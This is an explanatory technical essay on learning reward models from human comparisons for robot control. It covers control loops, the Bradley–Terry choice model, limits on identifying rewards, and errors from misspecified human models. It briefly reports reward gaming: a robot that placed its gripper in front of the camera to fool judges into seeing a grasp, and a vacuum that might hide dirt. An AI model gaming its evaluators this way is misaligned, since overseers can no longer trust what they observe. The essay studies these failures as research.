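# Learning reward and preference models from human feedback for robot control: what they can replace and what can be guaranteed

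## Models in robot control and what human feedback might replace

Preference-based learning derives a robot's objective from people's comparisons. A person watches or feels two samples of the robot's behaviour and says which is better. From many such answers, an algorithm infers what the person values and adjusts the robot to suit. Engineers usually instead write down equations for the machine, a numerical objective for it to pursue and, where a person takes part, a description of how that person moves or decides. These equations, which come from physics, physiology or psychology, are called analytical models, as opposed to functions that an algorithm fits to data. Much of the interest in preference-based learning comes from the hope that people's answers can replace some of these models.

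### The control loop

The plant is the physical system under control: the robot, its surroundings and any person mechanically coupled to it. A controller reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors, and an objective defines what counts as good behaviour. One joint is enough to show how the parts fit together. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, approximate each joint of a simulated running robot by

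$$\ddot{\theta} + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot{\theta} + \omega^2\theta = \frac{\tau}{I} + \eta .$$

Here θ is the joint angle, θ with one dot is its speed, and θ with two dots is its acceleration. ζ measures friction, ω is the joint's natural frequency, τ is the motor torque and I is the rotational inertia. The last term, η, covers everything the other terms leave out.

An engineer could send the motor a fixed sequence of torques and hope for the best, which is open-loop control. Closed-loop control computes the torque from what the sensors report:

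$$\frac{\tau}{I} = k_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + k_{\theta}\,\theta + k_{v}\,\dot{\theta},$$

where θ_ref is the angle the joint should reach and the three k's, the gains, are the settings of the controller. Putting the second equation into the first, and ignoring η, gives

$$\ddot{\theta} + (2\zeta\omega - k_{v})\,\dot{\theta} + (\omega^2 - k_{\theta})\,\theta = k_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} .$$

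The gains therefore let the engineer give the joint whatever friction and stiffness the task calls for, within the limits of the motor, but the engineer has to know ζ and ω to choose them. In a simulation by Vernade and colleagues, a sluggish joint with ω = 1 and ζ = 10 should respond like a brisk one with ω = 10 and ζ = 1, which requires k_v = 0, k_θ = −99 and k_ref = 100. Partway through the simulation, the friction drops to ζ = 0.1. With the old gains, the joint now has almost no damping, and a command to move from 0 to 30 degrees sends it to about 59 before it swings back. The correct k_v is now −19.8. An engineer with the equation and the new friction value can calculate this directly. Without them, someone has to find it by trial or let an algorithm adapt the gains as the joint moves.

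The objective is written separately. A common choice in control theory is to minimise the sum, over time, of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the command, each with a weight that the designer picks. Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a robot's behaviour by trial and error, maximises a sum instead. A reward function scores each step, and the algorithm looks for a policy (a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does) with the highest total score, called the return. The two fields also rank their aims differently. According to Vernade and colleagues, control engineers have historically treated optimality as secondary to stability because many designs in the literature are optimal on paper but unusable on a real machine.

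### Three roles for a person

A person can be part of the plant in this loop. The wearer of an exoskeleton, a powered frame around the legs, adds limb inertia to I and muscle torque to τ. An analytical model of the wearer draws on anatomy and physiology for the masses and lengths of body segments and for equations that relate muscle activity to force.

A person can also be another agent whose actions the robot must predict. A driver in the next lane doesn't touch the robot car, but the car's right manoeuvre depends on whether that driver will brake. The analytical model of the driver comes from psychology or economics. It might be a rule for how drivers keep their distance, or the assumption that each driver picks the action with the best outcome for themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (Samad, 2023) has categories for both cases, "human-in-the-plant" and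 "humans-in-multiagent-loops", and others for people who operate the machine or share control with it.

In preference-based learning, the person only judges results. The algorithm uses these judgments to estimate utilities, the hidden values that the person is assumed to attach to each option. This also requires a model, called a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer given the utilities.

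One person can hold two of these roles at once. An exoskeleton wearer who compares two gaits is both load and judge, and even a perfect model of the wearer's muscles would not show which gait they prefer. Control engineers have long found people a difficult component to handle. In *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues list two open problems, which are how to derive models of human behaviour and how to fit those models into the formal methods of feedback control.

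### Comparison queries and two uses for the answers

In a comparison query, a person judges which of two samples of behaviour is better. The experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used video clips one to two seconds long. The person could choose either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them, and answers took three to five seconds on average.

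One reason to ask people for comparisons is consistency, since Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Demonstrations would carry more information, but people often cannot provide good ones. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this to the difficulty of steering a robot by remote control and the number of joints involved. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people also often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A demonstration shows what to do at every instant, whereas a comparison yields at most one bit. Much of the research therefore concerns active learning, in which the algorithm picks the queries whose answers should be most informative.

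Researchers use the answers in two ways, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

The more modest use keeps the controller and tunes its settings, which are a few numbers such as the gains of the joint above or the step length of a walking machine. The algorithm estimates a utility over these settings and proposes new ones to try. Bıyık reports such estimates over four gait parameters for three exoskeleton users. Because the controller's structure does not change, anything an engineer has proved for every permitted setting also holds for the one the person ends up with.

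The more ambitious use is to learn a reward over movements and train a policy on it. Christiano and colleagues run three processes in parallel. In the first, a policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the algorithm selects pairs of clips of the resulting motion and sends them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model, a neural network, to all the answers so far, and the policy then trains on its new predictions. Because the controller is itself learned, there is no earlier proof about it to carry over.

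### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. In one group's paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had the robot demonstrate a policy, asked an expert to rank it against earlier ones, fitted a score to the ranking and used that score to search for the next policy. They intended the method for swarm robotics, the control of many small, cheap robots together. They explained in *APRIL* (2012) that an expert in that field can hardly write a reward or demonstrate what one robot should do, but can often rank what the robots did.

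Two papers from 2017 set the pattern for later work. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had an algorithm construct pairs of driving manoeuvres for people to compare, choosing them so that each answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks. Their simulated bodies had dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in the earlier continuous tasks of Akrour's group. With 700 human answers per task, the trained policies came close to those trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback and was used under that name to train language models.

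### Three claims of replacement

The statement that human feedback does away with models can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs.

**Replacing the written objective.** OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced work with Christiano that aimed to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions". In its main demonstration, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human answers, which took less than an hour of a person's time. For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor with weights of 0.3 on height, 0.1 on a term for motor effort and speed, and 0.05 on backward sliding. These weights do not follow from physics, and the handwritten reward produced a less elegant flip than the human feedback did.

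A hand-written reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. Human judges can be fooled too. In one of OpenAI's tasks, a robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Judges also cannot see some things that matter. The standard versions of Christiano's simulated tasks penalise large torques, but the researchers removed the penalty because torque does not show in a video. Somebody would still have to write that penalty for a real robot, because its motors can overheat. Comparisons can thus replace the part of an objective that shows in behaviour, as long as the judge is not fooled.

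The claim that human feedback can replace a model of the person is plausible for someone wearing an exoskeleton. Instead of using a muscle model to compute which assistance should suit a given leg, the engineer can try several settings and ask the wearer which is better. This replaces the muscle model with a choice model, which is much smaller but still makes an assumption about the person. The claim is much weaker for a driver in the lane next to an autonomous car. When a person judges a lane change, we learn what that person likes, but almost nothing about what the other driver will do. Bıyık mentions autonomous cars that fail to change lanes because they do not anticipate that other drivers will slow down when the car nudges in. Collecting more comparisons would not supply that prediction.

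**Replacing the model of the machine.** Akrour and colleagues already described their 2011 method as "simulator-free". They avoided simulation because the computation it requires grows faster than the size of the swarm, and because manufacturing differences between the robots make it inaccurate. For continuous control, however, most methods still used a known or estimated model of the machine until *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) combined preference learning with an algorithm that doesn't need one.

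A person's answer to a comparison query gives information about the goal, not about how the robot responds to a torque. Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that the policy depends on these dynamics while the utility does not. Trial and error removes the equations of motion from the controller, but the trials may still depend on them. The backflip took less than an hour of human time but about 70 hours of experience, all of it in a physics simulator, which is itself a large set of equations of motion. Sadigh and colleagues need the equations to generate their queries, because the manoeuvres they show must obey the dynamics of the car. A method can therefore have a policy that uses no analytical model and still need one for its training or its queries.

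### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppose someone is about to strap on an exoskeleton that an algorithm tuned with preferences. At least four different promises could come with it.

*Identification* means that unlimited answers would determine the reward, or at least the best policy. Comparisons cannot determine the reward exactly, because adding the same constant to every step's score changes no comparison between clips of equal length. This is why Christiano and colleagues have to fix the zero point and scale of their learned reward by convention. In practice, a learned reward is good enough if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. With identification, a wearer who keeps answering will eventually lead the system to the right objective, provided that the choice model is correct.

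*Performance* concerns how good the chosen behaviour is after a limited number of answers. The usual measure is regret, the value lost by using that behaviour instead of the best available one. Cumulative regret adds up this loss over all rounds, which matters to a wearer who has to walk through every bad trial. Some theorems instead bound the number of queries, and Sadigh and colleagues give such a bound for their method. Both kinds of result use the best available option as the standard, and that option may still be uncomfortable.

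*Stability* means that a system which starts near its intended motion stays near it or returns to it. If the joint's friction and stiffness are constant, it returns to its target when both brackets in its equation under feedback are positive. For more complicated machines, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and never increases as the system moves. Checking that it never increases requires knowing, or at least bounding, where the plant goes next, and the wearer's opinion of the gait does not provide that information.

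*Safety* means that the system never leaves its safe set, the states it is allowed to occupy. A stable system can still be unsafe. The joint that lost its friction will eventually settle at 30 degrees, because both of its brackets are positive, but if the wearer's knee must not bend past 45 degrees, the swing to 59 does harm before the joint settles. A joint that keeps wandering between 10 and 40 degrees is safe, even though it never settles.

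A reward also cannot easily replace a safe set. Wirth and colleagues point out that an event that must be avoided no matter what would need an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the usual learning algorithms, so designers choose an arbitrary large penalty instead. With any finite penalty, maximising expected return will still mean risking a fall when the chance is small enough and the reward gained elsewhere is large enough. This is true whether the reward is learned from comparisons or written by hand.

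## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward

How much an algorithm can learn from a person's answers depends on how it assumes that people answer. The usual assumption is a formula that the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two samples of behaviour, the probability that the person prefers A is

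$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{u(A)-u(B)}{c}\right)} .$$

The number c sets how noisy the person's answers are. When c is close to zero, the person almost always picks the option with the higher utility, and when c is very large, the answers are little better than random. A utility gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option at c = 1 and an 88% chance at c = 0.5. Mistakes are most common when the two options have nearly equal utility.

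The algorithm then looks for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If the person chose option w_i and rejected option l_i in query i, the probability of the whole set of answers, called the likelihood, is

$$L(u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{u(w_i)-u(l_i)}{c}\right)} .$$

Suppose an exoskeleton wearer compares settings A and B ten times and chooses A seven times. The likelihood is highest when the formula gives A a 70% chance, which happens at a utility gap of about 0.85c. If the wearer chose A all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, and there would be no finite estimate. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition for a finite estimate with a fixed list of options. The graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other.

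### The model of the person that remains

Removing the muscle equations still leaves this formula as a model of the wearer. It assumes that one number sums up the person's opinion of each option, that only the difference between two numbers matters, that the noise is the same for every pair, and that the curve relating the difference to a probability has this exact shape. These are assumptions about psychology, and if they are wrong, the learned reward can be wrong too.

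Comparisons reveal less about a reward under weaker assumptions about how people choose. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ from option to option and proves that comparisons alone then cannot separate utility from noise. The paper solves this by adding questions about single options, such as whether an option passes a given threshold. Two different thresholds are sufficient. According to *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the size of a utility gap is difficult or impossible to recover if the shape of the curve relating utility gaps to choice probabilities is unknown. The paper's algorithm therefore estimates only which of two options is better, using a majority vote.

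Even when the formula is exactly right, comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the utilities, because only differences between utilities affect the answers. They cannot determine the scale either. Doubling both c and every utility leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so comparisons cannot distinguish strong preferences with noisy answers from weak preferences with careful ones. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting c to 1. *CRED* (2026), which tested preference learning on robot tasks with 25 people, instead normalises the reward's weights to unit length.

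When tuning a controller, neither ambiguity affects which setting ranks highest. But because the reward's zero point is arbitrary, comparisons cannot show whether the top setting is any good. A wearer who dislikes every setting can give the same answers as one who likes them all. To find out, an engineer has to ask a different kind of question, for example whether the wearer would keep the device on for an hour.

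A gap in the queries can also leave part of a reward undetermined. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of speed, smoothness and energy use. If the robot walks at the same speed in both clips of every pair, the speed term cancels out of every comparison, and its weight cannot be learned from any number of answers.

### Three proofs for the partial-return model

To learn a reward for movements, the algorithm also needs a rule for calculating a clip's utility. Christiano et al. and Sadigh et al. used the sum of the rewards within the clip, known as the partial return. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work still does.

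*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines what this rule would reveal under ideal conditions, with unlimited answers to every possible pair of clips of a given length, all produced by the choice model itself. The model is identifiable if every reward that fits these answers has the same best policies as the true reward. The paper proves that the partial-return model can fail this test in three situations.

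Even error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to identify the best policy. In their example, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky action earns a prize half the time and −10 the other half. With a prize of 11, the risky action is better, since it earns 0.5 on average. With a prize of 9, it earns −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who compares clips of the outcomes without error will rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so their answers don't show which action is better.

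Noise helps here because the frequency of mistakes shows how large a gap is. At c = 5, the person would choose the safe result over the loss 88% of the time. They would choose the prize over the safe result 90% of the time if the prize is 11 and 86% if it is 9, so enough answers would show which action is better. At c = 1, however, they would make about one mistake in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and one in 8,000 if it is 9, so telling the two apart would take more answers than anyone will collect.

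In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion more generally, that noisy comparisons can determine more about a reward than noiseless ones. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Simulations by Knox and colleagues support this warning. When a gamble gave a reward of 1,000 or −50, rewards learned from 3,000 partial-return comparisons did not lead to near-optimal behaviour in any of ten small grid worlds, with or without noise. When it gave 100 or −1,000, they led to near-optimal behaviour in all ten with noise and in none without it.

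The problem can arise even when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose a robot can finish a task either in one step with a penalty of 2 or in two steps with smaller penalties. Comparisons of one-step clips can show that each of the two steps is better than the single step. But if the comparisons are noise-free, they can't show whether the smaller penalties are 0.5 each, which makes the two-step route better, or 1.5 each, which makes it worse.

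**Tasks of variable length.** Take a robot that loses 1 point per step and reaches its goal in 5 steps. Now add 2 to the reward of every step. In a comparison between two three-step clips, both sums rise by 6, the difference stays the same, and so does the probability of every answer. The effect on whole tasks is very different:

| Behaviour | Return at −1 per step | Return at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
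| Reaches the goal in 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
| Takes a detour and arrives in 7 steps | −7 | 7 |
| Still wandering after 100 steps | −100 | 100 |

Under the true reward the robot should finish quickly, but under the shifted reward it gains by never finishing. Noise in the comparisons does not help distinguish the two rewards, because both give exactly the same probability for each comparison result.

**One-step clips and the discount factor.** Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A one-step clip has only t = 0, so γ does not affect the comparison. Suppose a robot can earn 1 now or 3 two steps from now. The later reward is worth 2.43 now at γ = 0.9, so waiting is better, but only 0.75 at γ = 0.5. One-step comparisons can show that 3 is better than 1, but not how long it is worth waiting for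 the 3. This matters most in training language models, where comparisons usually cover one step. It matters less for robots because their clips are normally longer and the engineer often chooses γ in advance.

### Judging clips by regret

Knox and colleagues proposed a different rule, in which people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest return that the robot can still expect from state s. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip that starts in s_0 and ends in s_n is

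$$\text{regret} = V^{*}(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^{*}(s_n)\right).$$

The regret model uses the same choice formula, with negative regret as the utility. Suppose the robot is 5 steps from its goal. One clip shows it taking 3 steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking 3 steps away. Both have a partial return of −3, so the partial-return model predicts that each clip is equally likely to be preferred. The first clip leaves the robot 2 steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0. The second leaves it 8 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6. At c = 1, the regret model predicts that more than 99% of answers will favour the first clip.

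The two rules can also give opposite predictions. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes such a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, whereas the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

The regret model passes their identifiability test, even with noiseless answers. Clips made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so with unlimited answers the best clips rank highest. Together, the actions in those clips determine the best policies. The model also rules out the harmful constant shift. If each step earned +1, stepping into the goal would be a mistake because no more reward would follow, so a person judging by regret would answer differently.

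This stronger result requires more of the person, who must recognise the best behaviour from each state to judge a clip by regret. That takes a good idea of how the machine responds and what it could still achieve. This is easy in the car example, but a wearer who feels three steps of an unfamiliar gait may have no idea what the exoskeleton could have done instead. The model also assumes that people favour good decisions over lucky outcomes. The learning algorithm also needs V* for every candidate reward it considers, and computing V* requires either equations of motion or extensive trials. Knox and colleagues reduced this work by approximating V* from the results of 70 policies prepared in advance.

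Knox and colleagues used a simple delivery game to test which rule people follow. They taught online workers the game's rewards, then asked them to compare three-step routes. The data are 1,812 answers from 50 people. The partial-return model assigned the actual answers a typical probability of 54%, and the regret model 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These probabilities are converted from the losses the team reports. Both models do better than chance, but neither predicts single answers well. When the researchers fitted the weights to the data, the value of the end state counted 94% as much as the partial return, and the value of the start state 53%. Both figures would be 100% under the regret model and zero under the partial-return model.

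People also find regret harder to work out. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to judge by either partial return or regret in one game, then asked them for comparisons in another. Only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers attribute the failure of the regret training to mental fatigue.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a less demanding alternative, the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate of the future return to the partial return. The model separates what the person wants from what they believe the machine can do, since that belief may be wrong.

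### Which ambiguities matter for control

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the best policy. But the scale matters once an engineer adds a handwritten term, such as a penalty on torque, which people cannot judge from video. A penalty of 0.1 may dominate the learned reward at one scale and be negligible at another, and noise-free comparisons cannot determine which scale is right.

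Another harmless change is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for finished states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For the robot that loses 1 per step, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and let γ be 1. Each step towards the goal then earns 0 instead of −1, and each step away earns −2. The direct route's total rises from −5 to 0 and the seven-step detour's from −7 to −2. The added terms cancel except at the start and the goal, which both routes share, so both gain 5 and the direct route remains best.

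A constant added to every step does not cancel in this way, so its total grows with the number of steps. This is dangerous if the robot's behaviour decides when the episode ends, but harmless if every episode has the same length. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the length of all episodes, and the software library imitation requires this by default for its preference-learning algorithm. Its documentation gives another reason: the rule for ending an episode can reveal the task. In CartPole, a standard test in which the episode ends when a pole falls over, an algorithm can succeed by learning only that the reward is positive, so success on such a test is weak evidence that the algorithm learned much from people.

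Queries can also determine the constant directly if they include clips in which the task ends at different times. Suppose the robot arrives after 1 step and rests for 2 in one three-step clip, and arrives after 3 steps in another. The algorithm assumes that resting earns exactly 0. Under the true reward, the clips score −1 and −3, so people should prefer the early arrival in 88% of comparisons at c = 1. Adding 2 to every step before arrival changes the scores to 1 and 3 and lowers the expected share to 12%.

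Knox and colleagues tested the effect of such pairs in their human data, scoring random actions as 0 and optimal behaviour as 1. With the pairs included, the partial-return model led to near-optimal behaviour. Without them, it scored −12.7, while the regret model scored 0.999. The remedy depends on people also treating the time after the task as worth nothing, and someone who wants the robot to finish so that it can start another job may not treat it that way.

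When people compare complete episodes from the same starting state and chance plays no part, partial return and regret give the same preference probabilities, so the engineer doesn't need to know which rule people follow. If the episodes differ in length, the comparisons also reveal a constant shift in the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave potential shaping undetermined, but this doesn't affect the best policy. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that one answer about a long episode gives little indication of which moment made it good or bad.

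Harmless ambiguities in a reward can become harmful when the system's dynamics change, for instance when a reward learned in simulation is used on a real robot. Suppose a fast step slips half the time in the simulator and earns −1 on average, while a slow step always earns −3. The −1 could come from −10 for a slip and 8 for a clean step, or from 0 for a slip and −2 for a clean step. The fast step is better under both rewards, and people who judge decisions by regret, ignoring luck, would give the same answers under both. On a real floor where the fast step slips nine times in ten, it would earn −8.2 on average under the first reward and −0.2 under the second, so it would still be better than the slow step only under the second.

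Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data depend only on the expected return of each action, the learned reward can take any average value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Comparisons by partial return would distinguish the two rewards in this example, because the clean step is better than the slip under one and worse under the other. Skalse and colleagues also suggest gathering data in several environments, which for the walking robot could mean asking people about the same steps on floors with different grip.

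## What happens when the model of human choice is wrong

When people don't answer as the choice formula predicts, the formula is misspecified, and an algorithm can become very confident in the wrong reward.

Suppose an exoskeleton wearer compares two settings on ten-minute walks. Setting A feels soft at first but tires the legs, so it is worth 3 in the first minute and 1 in each of the other nine, or 12 in total. Setting B feels stiff at first but saves effort, so it is worth 1 in the first minute and 2 in each of the other nine, or 19 in total. At c = 1, a wearer who judged the whole walk would choose B in 99.9% of answers, but one who judged only the first minute would choose A in 88% of them. From the second wearer's answers, an algorithm that assumes the wearer judges the whole walk would infer that A is worth 2 more than B, when it is really worth 7 less. Collecting more answers would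 make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates biases of this kind in demonstrations, where the algorithm infers a reward from how a person acts. In one grid world, a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond their horizon. If people were noisily rational, as is usually assumed, they would take better actions exponentially more often, and the walk would be evidence that the distant reward isn't worth much more than the near one. In some of the simulations, the algorithm did worse under this assumption than it would have by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial guess.

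Knowing the type of bias a person has helps a lot. In many of the simulations, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A bias can also make behavior more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their driving gave almost no information about the reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their driving removed about half of the uncertainty about the reward. If an algorithm correctly assumed that the exoskeleton wearer counted only the first minute, it could treat the answers as evidence about that minute, and the engineer could ask other questions about the remaining nine.

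### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

No model of a person will be exactly right, so an engineer needs to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result, both for demonstrations. The paper measures error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. It measures error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

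For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, a person can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still have their reward inferred badly wrong. There is always a possible person for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its largest possible value. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person fits the assumed model except when θ is close to 0, when they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around the number 1. If the only demonstration is a 1, the algorithm infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. The interval can be as narrow as we like, so the person barely differs from the assumed model overall. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice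 because the bias has to fall exactly on the demonstrated actions.

The encouraging result is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\Vert\,\text{model})\right].$$

Here θ* is the true reward parameter and θ with a tilde is the inferred one. If the divergence halves, so does the bound. The result needs two assumptions:

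- Exactly one reward fits the data best.
- The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, is a dome that bends downwards at a rate of at least κ everywhere. This must hold for both the person and the model.

The second assumption means that if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid that breaks this rule. Going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Robots could easily face similar cases, since the same first step can belong to both a very cautious route and a very fast one. The first assumption is also doubtful, because several rewards often fit the same behaviour even when the human model is correct.

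For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most a constant times the difference between the assumed discount factor and the person's own. The constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, their formula gives a limit of 400, although the divergence in such a task can't exceed about 100. The bound shows that the error disappears as the two factors approach each other, but it doesn't give an engineer a usable margin.

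Their experiments went better than these constants suggest. In three grid worlds, with simulated people who either discounted the future too steeply or underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward error fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal flying towards this policy. In every test, however, the algorithm had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and a reward with many weights leaves more room for error.

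People who are still learning, such as new exoskeleton wearers, raise a further difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that knowing an agent learns to act well generally isn't enough to recover its full preferences, since the agent may reveal little about how it ranks the poorer actions. The paper does obtain guarantees for noisily rational learners, but such a learner would already have to know the exact value of every action.

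### Exact conditions for demonstrations

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far a demonstrator may depart from the standard models before inference fails, and show that this depends on what the reward is for. If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong only about the amount of noise. If the reward only needs to identify the best policies, the demonstrator must take the best actions most often in every state and every other action at least occasionally. A short-sighted demonstrator fails this looser condition wherever a nearby reward draws them away from the best action. An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no departure under either standard.

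They also show that a slightly wrong discount factor can cause very large errors, which seems to contradict the bound by Hong and colleagues. The assumption of a unique reward explains much of the difference. Without it, many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well because they differ only by the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is harmless only if γ is the right discount factor. If the algorithm uses 0.90 and the correct factor is 0.95, an error of 0.05 × Φ(s′) remains at every step. For a state with Φ = 1,000, the robot's reward is wrong by 50 every time it enters that state, and the data do not limit the size of Φ. This could not happen in the grid worlds of Hong and colleagues, because only the value of the goal was unknown.

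Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between rewards. Doubling a reward produces one that is far from the original but has the same best policy, while some small changes can completely alter the robot's behaviour.

### What carries over to comparisons

These theorems concern demonstrations, and only parts of them apply to comparisons. The construction behind the discouraging result puts a large bias in a tiny interval of actions, where it adds little to the divergence. This doesn't work for comparisons because a comparison has only two answers, so a small divergence means the probability of each answer is nearly right.

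A model of human choice that is only slightly wrong can still lead a robot to make the wrong trade-off. Suppose a person compares mishaps with an ordinary step, at c = 1. A stumble is worse than the step by 4 and a fall by 10, so the person would rather the robot stumbled twice than fell once. Now suppose they press the wrong button once in every hundred answers. Even with unlimited answers, an algorithm that ignores these slips will estimate the gaps as 3.6 and 4.6, and a robot trained on these estimates would choose one fall over two stumbles. The estimates still rank the three outcomes correctly, which may be enough for choosing among a few controller settings.

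The dome assumption is easier to satisfy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the choice formula satisfies it as long as the weights are bounded and the queries vary every feature independently. But the person's real answers must satisfy it too, and a neural-network reward usually won't. Whether potential shaping causes trouble depends on the queries. Comparisons of short clips by partial return generally reveal a shaping term, because the clips end in different states. Comparisons of complete episodes don't reveal it, so a wrong discount factor is still dangerous with those queries.

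*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers learning from comparisons when the algorithm must estimate the robot's state from incomplete observations, using an imperfect model of the machine. Errors in the estimated state add a term to the bound on the reward error, which already has a term for too few answers. Asking more questions reduces only the term for too few answers.

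### Options the person did not have

An algorithm that learns from a person's choice also needs information about the options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

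Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grid worlds with lava. In the worst type, the robot wrongly believes that the best route was available to the person, and the person also had routes that the robot doesn't know about. Suppose a person has two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot thinks the options were this route and several shorter, safer ones, it will infer that the person wants long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. The average loss for this type was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and about zero for the two most similar types. The median loss was zero for every type and the largest loss was 24.7, so a few disasters account for most of that average. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming that the person had more options, which makes the worst type less likely.

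Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the options are the two clips on the screen. The problem can return if people judge clips by regret and are wrong about what the robot could have done. A person who thinks a slow robot could have run will mark down a clip that shows its best possible walk. Inattention also remains a problem, because a judge who watches only the feet is comparing something different from what the algorithm has recorded.

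### People who disagree

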